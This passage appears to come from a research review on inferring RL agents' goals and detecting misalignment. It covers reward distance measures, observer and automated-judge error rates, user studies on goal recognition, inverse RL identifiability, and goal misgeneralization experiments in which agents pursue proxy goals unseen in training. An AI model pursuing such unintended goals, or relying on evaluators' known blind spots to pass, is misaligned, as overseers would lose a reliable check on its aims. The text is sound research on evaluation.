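Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the action $a$. The term $\mu(s)$ is the average reward the agent would get if a random action in $s$ led to a random state, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of $\mu$ over randomly drawn states. If shaping raises $R(s,a,s')$, the other terms together fall by the same amount. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

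$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Suppose the user's rewards for reaching A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the agent's are 2, 0 and 1. In this simple case, putting the rewards in standard form just means subtracting their average, which leaves 1, 0, −1 for the user and 1, −1, 0 for the agent. If all transitions are equally common, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5.

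While A is available, the agent goes to A and an observer sees nothing wrong. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. The EPIC distance is 0.5 in both situations, so it detects the difference even while the agent is still going to A.

A small EPIC distance also comes with a guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent with the best policy for $R_B$ loses at most

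$$16K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

of the reward that the best policy for $R_A$ would earn. $K$ is at least 1 and grows when the chosen transitions poorly represent those the agents encounter. The bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, it exceeds the largest possible loss as soon as the distance passes 0.125. A large distance doesn't guarantee any loss, since there may be nothing the agent can do in its environment that makes a difference.

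Skalse and colleagues object that the guarantee covers only agents with the best possible policies, which trained agents seldom have. Their own distances, called STARC, come with both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss and apply to any pair of policies. STARC also treats two functions as the same if they only divide the reward differently among the possible results of an action. Say a jump succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for landing and 0 for falling has the same average as a reward of 5 either way. A STARC distance standardises each function with a step $c$ that removes these differences as well as shaping, divides by a measure of size $n$, and then applies an ordinary distance $m$:

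$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

STARC's bounds are tighter, but its distances depend on the environment. In CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, a reward for the coin and a reward for the exit agree everywhere the agent can go, apart from scale, so their STARC distance is zero. To detect the difference, the evaluator has to include levels with the coin elsewhere. EPIC distances similarly depend on the choice of transitions, and Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all those that could realistically happen. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC's standard form may require values for transitions outside a learned reward function's training data, where the function can be inaccurate.

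Both distances need a reward function for the agent, but a trained policy doesn't come with one known to be its goal. An evaluator has to infer it from behaviour, and that inference is uncertain. *The Alignment Auditor*, which applies this kind of inference to language models, criticises methods that settle on one overconfident estimate, and infers a distribution over objectives instead. With such a distribution, an evaluator could average the distance from the intended goal, weighting each candidate by its posterior probability. For example, if the user prefers A to B to C, and the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have the user's preferences or those of the agent in the example above, the average distance is 0.25.

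### Aligned or not, recognised or not

An agent either pursues the intended goal or doesn't, and observers either attribute that goal to it or don't. Imagine that an evaluator tests 100 agents, of which 90 pursue the intended goal, and that observers give one verdict on each (the numbers are invented):

| | Observers say "intended goal" | Observers say "another goal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues the intended goal | 81 | 9 (false alarms) | 90 |
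| Agent does not | 6 (misses) | 4 (caught) | 10 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The observers attribute the intended goal to 87 agents, so the score is 87%. This is close to the true figure of 90%, but only because the false alarms and the misses partly cancel out. The observers catch 4 of the 10 misaligned agents. Of the 87 agents that pass, 6 are misaligned, or about 7%, compared with 10% of all the agents.

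Overall accuracy hides the problem too. The observers are right about 85 agents, but someone who always answered "intended goal" would be right about 90. The F1 score, the measure used in the earlier comparison of GRAIL and GRAQL, is 0.92 here if the evaluator is looking for aligned agents and 0.35 if the evaluator is looking for misaligned ones.

Automated judges show the same pattern. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) tests language models as judges of whether an agent's goal, plan and actions fit together. In one test, a judge had an accuracy of 0.94 but found only a third of the errors. Only about one in seven of the errors it reported was real. False alarms can be common even when the task sounds easy. The automatic checker in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* wrongly marked 18 of 37 simulations as misaligned, in some cases because it failed to connect "Wi-Fi" with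 "internet".

An evaluator who knows the observers' error rates can correct the score. Let $a$ be the share of aligned agents to which observers attribute the intended goal, $b$ the share of misaligned agents to which they attribute it, and $p$ the share of agents that are aligned. The score $s$ is then

$$s = ap + b(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{s-b}{a-b}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.6, so $p$ is (0.87 − 0.6)/0.3 = 0.9, the true figure. These observers would give a group with no aligned agents a score of 60%. If $b$ were 0.8 instead, the same score of 87% would mean that only 70% of the agents were aligned. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, as they would be for observers who saw only CoinRun's training levels, the score would contain no information about alignment.

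The score therefore measures alignment only where someone has tested the observers on agents whose goals are known. This requires many misaligned agents. If observers catch 4 out of only 10, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The evaluator also can't assume that each agent pursues the goal its training rewarded, as the CoinRun experiments showed. The error rates may not carry over to other kinds of misalignment, since an observer who is good at spotting agents that seek the exit may be bad at spotting agents that chase yellow objects.

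Misses may be common, since observers of learning agents may project the task's goal onto the agent (*Can you see how I learn?*, 2025). An evaluator who tells observers what the agent is for could make this worse.

Reducing the verdict to two categories also loses information. If an agent chases yellow objects and observers say it wants the exit, its misalignment counts as detected, but anyone who relied on that answer to fix the agent would fix the wrong thing. An agent with no goal also belongs in the bottom row, but observers with a fixed list of goals can't report that it has none. Measures of goal-directedness, such as those that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) discusses, address separately whether an agent has a goal. People can also disagree about which row an agent belongs in. The Alan Turing Institute's *Agent Goal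 Misalignment Testing* notes that telling intended from unintended results can be subjective when the stated objective is ambiguous.

### When the mismatch starts with the user

The measures above take the intended goal as given and look for a gap between it and the agent's behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, locate the trouble earlier, in how the user states the goal. They represent a goal as a set of facts that should be true at the end. The stated goal $G^H$ is misaligned with the user's real goal $G^*$ if the robot has at least one plan $\pi$ that achieves what the user said but not what the user wants:

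$$T(\pi) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad T(\pi) \not\supseteq G^*$$

$T(\pi)$ is the set of facts that are true after the robot carries out the plan $\pi$, given its real abilities and starting point. In the paper's example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's quickest plan uses some poor tea leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user was hoping for good ones. The user's stated goal is "tea is made", while the real goal also includes "the leaves are good".

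This definition involves no observer and no probabilities. The request is misaligned even if the robot happens to use the good leaves, because the robot could have used the poor ones. An observer who watched the robot make good tea might infer that it had the intended goal and not notice the gap in the request.

Mechergui and Sreedharan trace such gaps to users' false beliefs about the agent. People word their requests for the plan they expect the agent to follow, and they leave out details they can't imagine being different, such as that tea should be made with water.

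The robot can use those false beliefs to recover the real goal. In the example, the user also gives it a plan to put a ladder by the cupboard, climb it, get the good leaves and make tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders, so the robot works out what the user thinks the plan would lead to. Besides the tea, the result includes the good leaves, the ladder's new position and the robot's use of it. If the plan would succeed in the world as the user imagines it, the real goal includes the tea and any combination of the other three, or none of them, which leaves eight possibilities. The robot narrows these down by asking as few questions as possible about which facts matter, and then finds a plan of its own.

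Mechergui and Sreedharan chose goals rather than rewards partly because they expected people to find goals much easier to specify. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) later tested this with users in *Goals vs. Rewards*. People strongly preferred goals, but even non-experts were just as good at specifying and interpreting reward functions. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) extend the approach in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* to tasks where actions can have uncertain results. They look for bottleneck states, which may be subgoals the user took for granted, and ask the user about them.

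A false belief about the agent can also mislead the user as an observer. If the robot wants to make good tea but can't reach the good leaves, it may settle for the poor ones. A user who thinks it can climb ladders will wrongly conclude that it doesn't care about quality. An evaluator could discover these false alarms by testing such observers on robots with known goals, but only if those robots can't climb ladders either.

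## How well do people recognise the goals of trained agents?

Towers and colleagues tested observers on agents with known goals in the arcade game Ms. Pacman. The player steers a character through a maze, eating dots while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them too. The researchers trained four agents on the same game, each with a different reward:

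| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 for each pill or blue ghost |
| Survive | 0.5 for every time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every time step alive |

They included "lose a life" to test whether people recognise a goal that makes no sense to a human player as readily as one that does.

A hundred people from North America and the UK then tried to identify the goals. Each question showed a moment in the game, gave an explanation of an agent's behaviour there, and offered the four goals as answers, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

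| Explanation | What people were given | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Predicted rewards | a text and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | a sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 8 |
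| Saliency map | a picture highlighting what most influenced the next move | 22.5% | 5 |

By guessing alone, about 5 people in 100 would get at least three right, so only the videos made a large difference.

Only the video explanation shows the agent playing, so most of the study tests whether people can work out a goal from an explanation. The 53% is the closest the study comes to testing whether they can recognise a goal from behaviour, but no participant simply watched an agent play a whole game and then named its goal.

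Viewers in Ying and colleagues' study were much better at recognising the goals of moving trapezoids, even though they had 36 goals to choose from. Ms. Pacman may be harder because the character eats dots wherever it goes, whatever the agent's goal. For three of the four agents, most of what a viewer sees is therefore a side effect.

### Which goals people confused

With the videos, accuracy ranged from 69.3% for the agent whose goal was energy pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the agent whose goal was dots. For the dots agent, people chose energy pills and ghosts about as often as the right answer. For the agent whose goal was to lose a life, 45% of answers were right, 28% were energy pills and ghosts, and 21% were survival. Towers and colleagues attribute such mistakes to overlapping strategies. For example, an agent whose goal is to catch ghosts and one whose goal is to be caught by them may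 both run towards them.

With predicted rewards, people were right about "lose a life" 50.5% of the time but averaged about 30% on the other goals. "Lose a life" was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could pick it out by the minus sign without understanding how the agent played.

When the explanations described the agent's next action, people were most accurate on "survive", at 46.5%. But they also chose that answer most often, 144 times out of 400, compared with 111 for dots, 86 for losing a life, and 59 for energy pills and ghosts. Someone who answered "survive" 36% of the time without reading the explanation would correctly identify about 36% of the agents whose goal was to survive, so much of the 46.5% may come from people's habit of choosing that answer.

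Towers and colleagues tentatively suggest that people preferred to believe the agents were trying to survive or eat dots rather than lose lives. This would fit people's general preference for goals that make sense. But people chose "energy pills and ghosts", which is also a sensible way to play, even less often than "lose a life". They may just have favoured the game's most familiar aims.

When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, 37% of the time, people gave dots as the goal of the agent that was trying to lose a life. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map helps only if the network relies on the parts of the screen that the person considers relevant to a goal. Taking the most common answer worked very well for Ying and colleagues' videos, but here it would give the wrong goal every time, even with more observers.

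### Feeling sure and being right

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer. The table combines the two highest and the two lowest confidence levels and gives the share of answers that were correct, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) |
| Predicted rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) |
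| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) |

People who felt surer were right more often with the videos, but with the other explanations, feeling confident rather than neutral made almost no difference to accuracy. People felt confident about more than half of their answers based on the next action, but only 28% of those confident answers were right. We can't calculate calibration exactly because "confident" isn't a probability, but people were overconfident by any ordinary meaning of the word.

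Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding at 3.56 for the videos and 3.50 for the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. They gave predicted rewards the lowest rating, 3.01, even though that explanation produced the second-highest accuracy.

People who spent longer overall were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.325), but correct answers took noticeably longer than wrong ones only with the next action. Towers and colleagues think these people used the time to imagine how the move could serve each goal, which would amount to inverse planning.

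The researchers list several weaknesses in their study. They asked only four questions per explanation, which is very few for judging any one person. They checked at the start that people understood the task but not whether they kept paying attention, and some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. The agents also sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly. This affects the scoring, because an answer counts as correct if it matches the reward used in training. If an agent had learned to pursue something else, as in CoinRun, an observer who noticed this would be marked wrong.

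### What people recognise without an explanation

Two earlier studies also trained agents on different rewards and asked people about them. Both included a comparison group that saw some behaviour without further explanation, and these groups are more useful for judging what people can infer from behaviour alone.

In the first study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues asked people which of two rewards a single agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. Towers and colleagues mistakenly describe the study as asking which of two agents was better. The study treats a goal as a set of priorities rather than a destination. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), which models how people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour, similarly represents the objective as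 a weighted sum of features.

One of Septon and colleagues' agents drove a car on a motorway and earned a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. One group of people watched short clips chosen at random from its driving, and another watched clips of moments when the choice of action mattered most. Two more groups saw still images from the same kinds of clips, with bar charts of how much of each reward the agent expected from each action.

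When asked to compare speeding up with changing lanes, people who saw only clips were right 18% of the time with random clips and 26% with selected ones. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, though the margins of error are wide enough that these people may not have done worse than guessing. The groups with charts were right 44% and 55% of the time.

The charts also helped overall, both on the motorway and in a second experiment with Pacman agents. But they nearly give people the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well. Researchers also have to build the agent to calculate each kind of reward separately, so an evaluator can't just add the charts to a finished agent.

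Septon and colleagues also had trouble working out the correct answers, because knowing an agent's rewards was not enough to tell them what it would prioritise. One Pacman agent earned 1 for a dot, 5 for an energy pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, yet it went mainly for dots because the maze contains so many of them. The researchers therefore had to determine each agent's priorities by observing its actions and reward estimates over several full games.

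Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three Pacman agents for the second study, *GANterfactual-RL*. One earned the game's normal rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for every step it survived. For each agent, people saw five still frames, each with the agent's chosen action, and picked the one or two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one, and also picking Pacman didn't count as wrong.

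The group that saw only the frames and actions scored an average of 0.8 out of 3. Someone who picked one object other than Pacman at random would average 0.6. Another group also saw *counterfactual explanations*, altered frames meant to show how the scene would have to change for the agent to act differently. For example, an agent that takes a detour but would go straight without a ghost there is probably avoiding the ghost. This group averaged 1.65.

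These explanations helped even though they were often wrong. When Huber and colleagues fed altered frames like these back to the Pacman agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. With frames from an older method, they did so 20% to 28% of the time. People who saw the older method's frames scored 1.18 on average, higher than the group with no explanation, but were less satisfied than that group.

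Huber and colleagues then asked people to choose which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither kind of explanation improved these choices. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts. So knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict how well it will do.

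An agent's actions can be easy to predict without any explanation if it does what a sensible player would do. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which of four objects it would attack next. One group saw only the agent's moves, their effects and the score. At 4 of the 14 decision points, at least three quarters of this group predicted correctly.

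But at one point, 77% of all participants expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, and it instead attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. Some of them pointed out that the tank threatened a friendly object. Participants' predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions.

Watching this agent also couldn't reveal that it expected large penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it never seemed to attack a friendly object unless it had no other option. Only eight people noticed this mistaken expectation, and all of them had seen charts of the agent's expected rewards. Anderson and colleagues trace the mistake to training, when the agent sometimes attacked its own side at random while exploring.

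### Watching agents learn

All of these studies used agents that had finished training, but the two experiments in *Can you see how I learn?* showed people videos of agents that were still learning. The researchers asked open questions rather than offering a list of goals, so observers could attribute any goal to the agents.

In the first experiment, nine people thought aloud while watching an agent learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The researchers asked them what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it acted as it did. They sorted 264 statements by theme, and 23 concerned the agent's goals. Observers said, for example, that the agent wanted to understand its surroundings, wanted to find a quick route, or seemed not to have grasped the task.

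They also said that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. The researchers see this as a sign that people project their own goals for a task onto the agent. But the observers may have been partly right. Falling into a hole ends the attempt, so an agent that wants the reward for reaching the exit has reason to avoid holes, even if it doesn't value safety for its own sake.

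In the second experiment, 34 people watched a robot learning to clean a room and a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine across a table. They saw each robot at an early, middle and late stage of training and wrote down what goals they thought it had. Their answers fell into four groups:

- achieving the task, such as finding the dirt or getting the box to its target
- doing the task well, such as quickly, accurately or safely
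- learning about the surroundings, such as how far the arm could reach
- having no goal

Safety came up again when one person said the arm wanted to place the box "safely" for the patient, although its reward depended only on the box's distance from the target and on delivery.

This experiment doesn't measure how often people recognise a goal from behaviour, because the researchers told participants the robots' objectives and rewards beforehand. An observer who wrote "clean the dirt" may have been repeating the instructions. But attributing extra aims is more informative when people already know the reward. The results are still best read as a catalogue of what people attribute to learning agents. One researcher did most of the sorting, and the agent in the first experiment looked like an elf, which may have encouraged people to describe it in human terms.

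In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined the 816 answers from the second experiment for misunderstandings. Observers often mistook exploration (trying actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know) for random behaviour, a lack of goals or a failure to learn. They also overlooked gradual improvement, or thought the robot had its priorities wrong. One said that avoiding furniture was clearly a primary goal of the cleaning robot.

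An agent can learn a lot from a failed attempt before its behaviour changes, so people who said it wasn't learning could easily be wrong. It is less clear whether the agent already had a goal. Early in training, an agent may know too little about its rewards for any goal to explain its choices, and the method used for the cleaning robot typically explores by making some moves at random. An observer who says "no goal" at that stage may be describing the agent's current behaviour correctly, even if further training would give it a goal.

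Hilpert and colleagues propose correcting the impression that the agent is learning nothing by showing observers a signal based on the size of its recent errors in predicting reward. They tested the signal in simulation, so it is still unknown whether it would improve people's judgements.

### Explaining the inference

An observer can also get help from a program that infers the goal and then explains how it reached its conclusion. This is *explainable goal recognition*. Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, give each observed step a score called the *weight of evidence*. With equal priors, the score for goal $g$ over an alternative $g'$ is

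$$\log \frac{P(g \mid \text{steps so far})}{P(g' \mid \text{steps so far})}$$

The method answers "why this goal?" by pointing to the step with the highest score. It answers "why not the other goal?" by pointing to the step with the lowest score and describing what the agent would have done there if it had been pursuing the other goal. It considers only steps at which $g$ was already the predicted goal.

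On the earlier grid, the coin became the likelier goal at the first step north. The score for the coin over the exit is 0.56 after that step and 2.56 after the next, so the method would use the second step north to explain "coin". It would use the first step north to explain "not the exit", adding that an agent heading for the exit would have gone east.

Alshehri and colleagues tried the method on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Three people marked the steps they thought best explained a program's inferences in 15 scenes. The method chose the same steps in 11 scenes for "why" questions and in 14 for "why not" questions.

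In a second experiment, 60 people watched short clips of a player, saw the program's output and said what they thought the goal was. The half who also received the explanations did better, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The researchers excluded the answers of 22 people who finished in under two minutes.

People who received explanations also rated the program as more reliable and safer. Greater trust is welcome if the program is right, but a program that had left the true goal off its list would explain its wrong answer in the same way, because it builds these explanations from its own probabilities. Alshehri and colleagues measured trust partly by how often people agreed with the program, but someone checking an agent's alignment also needs to know when to disagree.

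## What if several goals fit the same behaviour?

As long as the coin is at the exit, an observer who starts with a probability of 0.50 for each goal will still assign each goal 0.50 after a thousand runs. Once somebody moves the coin away from the exit, a single run can be enough to tell the two goals apart. On the earlier grid, where the coin and the exit were in different places, four steps were enough to raise the probability of "coin" to 0.93.

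A goal is *identifiable* if the available behaviour could in principle single it out. More observation helps when the agent makes mistakes or the observer has seen little of its behaviour, but not when two goals call for the same actions in every situation the observer can see.

### Many reward functions, one policy

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) identified a basic difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: many reward functions can make the same policy the best one. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because every policy is then equally good.

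To see how large the set can be, suppose that rewards depend only on the agent's state. A policy $\pi$ is then the best one if, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s'$ onwards if it follows the policy, with later rewards discounted. The condition means that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states.

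For example, an agent in a corridor of three squares can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end. It always goes right. Each turn it earns the reward of the square it is in, $R_1$, $R_2$ or $R_3$, and the discount is 0.9. Working out the values shows that going right is the best policy whenever

$$R_3 \ge R_2 \quad \text{and} \quad R_1 \le 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$$

The rewards (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.9, 1) and (0.8, 0, 1) all satisfy this, so all three explain the agent's behaviour perfectly. But if somebody closes the third square, an agent with rewards of (0, 0.9, 1) will settle in the middle, and an agent with rewards of (0.8, 0, 1) will go to the left end. An agent with rewards of (0, 0, 1) will have no preference between the two squares.

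Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects one reward function, but nothing in the behaviour favours it over the others that fit.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping, which came up earlier in comparing reward functions, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state some bounded number. If the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the additions come to

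$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each bracket cancels part of the one before. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping can't change which policy is best. Under the softmax rule it doesn't even change the agent's mistakes, since it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

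Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and multiplying by a positive number are the only changes to a reward function that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping is still the only addition with this guarantee for someone who knows certain things about how the environment works. So if two reward functions differ in a way that could affect what a competent agent does, an observer could see the difference in some environment.

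### How far other environments help

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call ambiguity *representational* if it comes only from how the goal is written down, such as its scale, and *experimental* if observing the agent in other environments could resolve it. The ambiguity between the coin and the exit is experimental. Amin and Singh also give an algorithm for an observer who can choose the environments in which to watch the agent. The number of environments needed to determine the rewards of $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. In a simple maze, the algorithm did much better than methods that used a single environment.

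Observers can't always choose the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a machine that acts for the same person in one task after another. Whenever the machine surprises the person by acting badly, the person shows it the right policy. The paper proves an upper limit on the number of surprises without assuming anything about the tasks. The machine may still not learn the whole reward function, since the tasks may never test some parts of it.

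Under stronger assumptions, two environments can be enough to determine the reward function except for a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that value some variety in their actions as well as reward, so they choose much as the softmax rule predicts. An observer who knows such an agent's policy in one environment can still pick any value for each state and find a reward function to match. If the observer also knows the agent's policy in a second environment that is different enough, only the constant remains unknown.

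This is consistent with the result that shaping is undetectable in every environment, because Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action, but not on where the action leads. A shaping term then has to be an average over the action's possible results. If actions have different results in the second environment, the altered reward function will usually stop fitting the agent's behaviour. But *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the observer can't distinguish the new reward function from the original if one shaping term produces it in the first environment and another produces it in the second.

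### If the agent can err in any way

All these results assume that the agent chooses well, or departs from the best choice in a way the observer knows. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the agent's competence and biases. An observer who knows the complete policy $\pi$ needs to find a pair for which

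$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of the reward function. Watching the agent in more environments won't necessarily help, because a planner like this can also produce whatever the agent does there.

Such planners are contrived, so the obvious reply is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they find that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. For the CoinRun agent, the absurd explanations would be that

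- it wants nothing, and runs right regardless
- it wants only to make exactly the moves it makes, and is good at getting what it wants
- it wants to avoid making those moves, and always picks the worst action available.

Each of these pairs needs only a little more code than the policy alone. No correct pair can be much simpler than that, because it has to contain enough information to generate the policy.

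Reversing both the goal and the planning in the true pair also gives a pair that fits the same behaviour. For example, an agent that wants coins and is good at getting them acts just like one that hates coins but plans as if it loved them. The two descriptions differ by only a couple of minus signs, so preferring the simpler one hardly helps to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that, for people, the true pair is much more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's goals and biases would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is the weakest step in their argument, and they offer it only as a conjecture. A person's policy is also very complicated, and the shortest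 way to describe it might involve what the person wants, though the mirror image would still be a problem in that case.

The observer therefore has to assume something that behaviour can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. They suggest that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

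Even a weak assumption can help. If the observer assumes that agents are better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite, that rules out the mirror image, in which the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to pursue. The softmax rule builds in this assumption by making $\beta$ positive. The assumption doesn't rule out an agent that wants only to make the moves it makes, which is an extreme case of Schachner and Carey's movement-based goals, so the observer has to give that goal a low prior or leave it off the list. With no assumptions at all, the observer can't rule out any goal, even after seeing the agent's entire policy, but if the observer knows how the agent errs, behaviour in two suitable environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant.

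### Goal misgeneralization

An agent in training faces a similar ambiguity. If several goals earn the same reward on the training levels, the reward can't determine which of them the agent will pursue elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in trained agents, using four games:

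| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin in a random place | ran to the end, generally past the coin |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the top right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | yellow line to reach | yellow gem and red line | went for the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

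In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent sometimes even tried to collect the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. While keys were scarce, an agent that wanted keys for their own sake would have behaved much like one that wanted them to open chests.

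A little variety in training can make a large difference. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, CoinRun agents became much less likely to run past it in the test. The maze agent needed more variety. It kept relying on location until the researchers placed the cheese at random within quite a large region around the corner.

The researchers also tested whether the CoinRun agent was trying to reach the wall at the end of the level or just to keep moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Moving right is therefore a better description of its pursued goal than reaching the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so someone who examined only those estimates would have attributed the wrong goal.

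Shah and colleagues added examples with other kinds of training and a stricter definition, which requires that the agent also be *capable* of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. In one of their games, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters that chase it. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

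In another example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept losing points, although it could see its reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. It had lost its competence, so its behaviour gave no evidence about its goal.

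The same thing happened without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked questions such as "What's 6?", as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

It is less clear why agents learn one goal rather than another. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about these experiments, guesses that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that succeeds in training. For instance, "go to the end" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The post proposes ways to test this idea but reports no such tests.

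### Pong, and easier versions of old games

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later found a similar problem in Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. They built agents that make decisions through steps a person can read, and found that one agent largely ignored the ball and moved according to the position of its opponent's paddle. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the height of its paddle had a correlation above 0.99 with the height of the ball.

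When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both the agent and ordinary neural networks trained on the same game did no better than random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem beforehand, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles. When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained the agent, it learned to play whether or not the opponent was visible.

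Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but it doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agents stopped playing competently. They may have been trying to return the ball, using the opponent's paddle to tell where the ball was, or they may have learned only to copy the paddle. Hiding the opponent can't show which explanation is right, because either kind of agent would play badly without seeing the paddle.

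In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts by making many Atari games easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the easier version the cars stand still. If an agent does worse on the easier version, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason.

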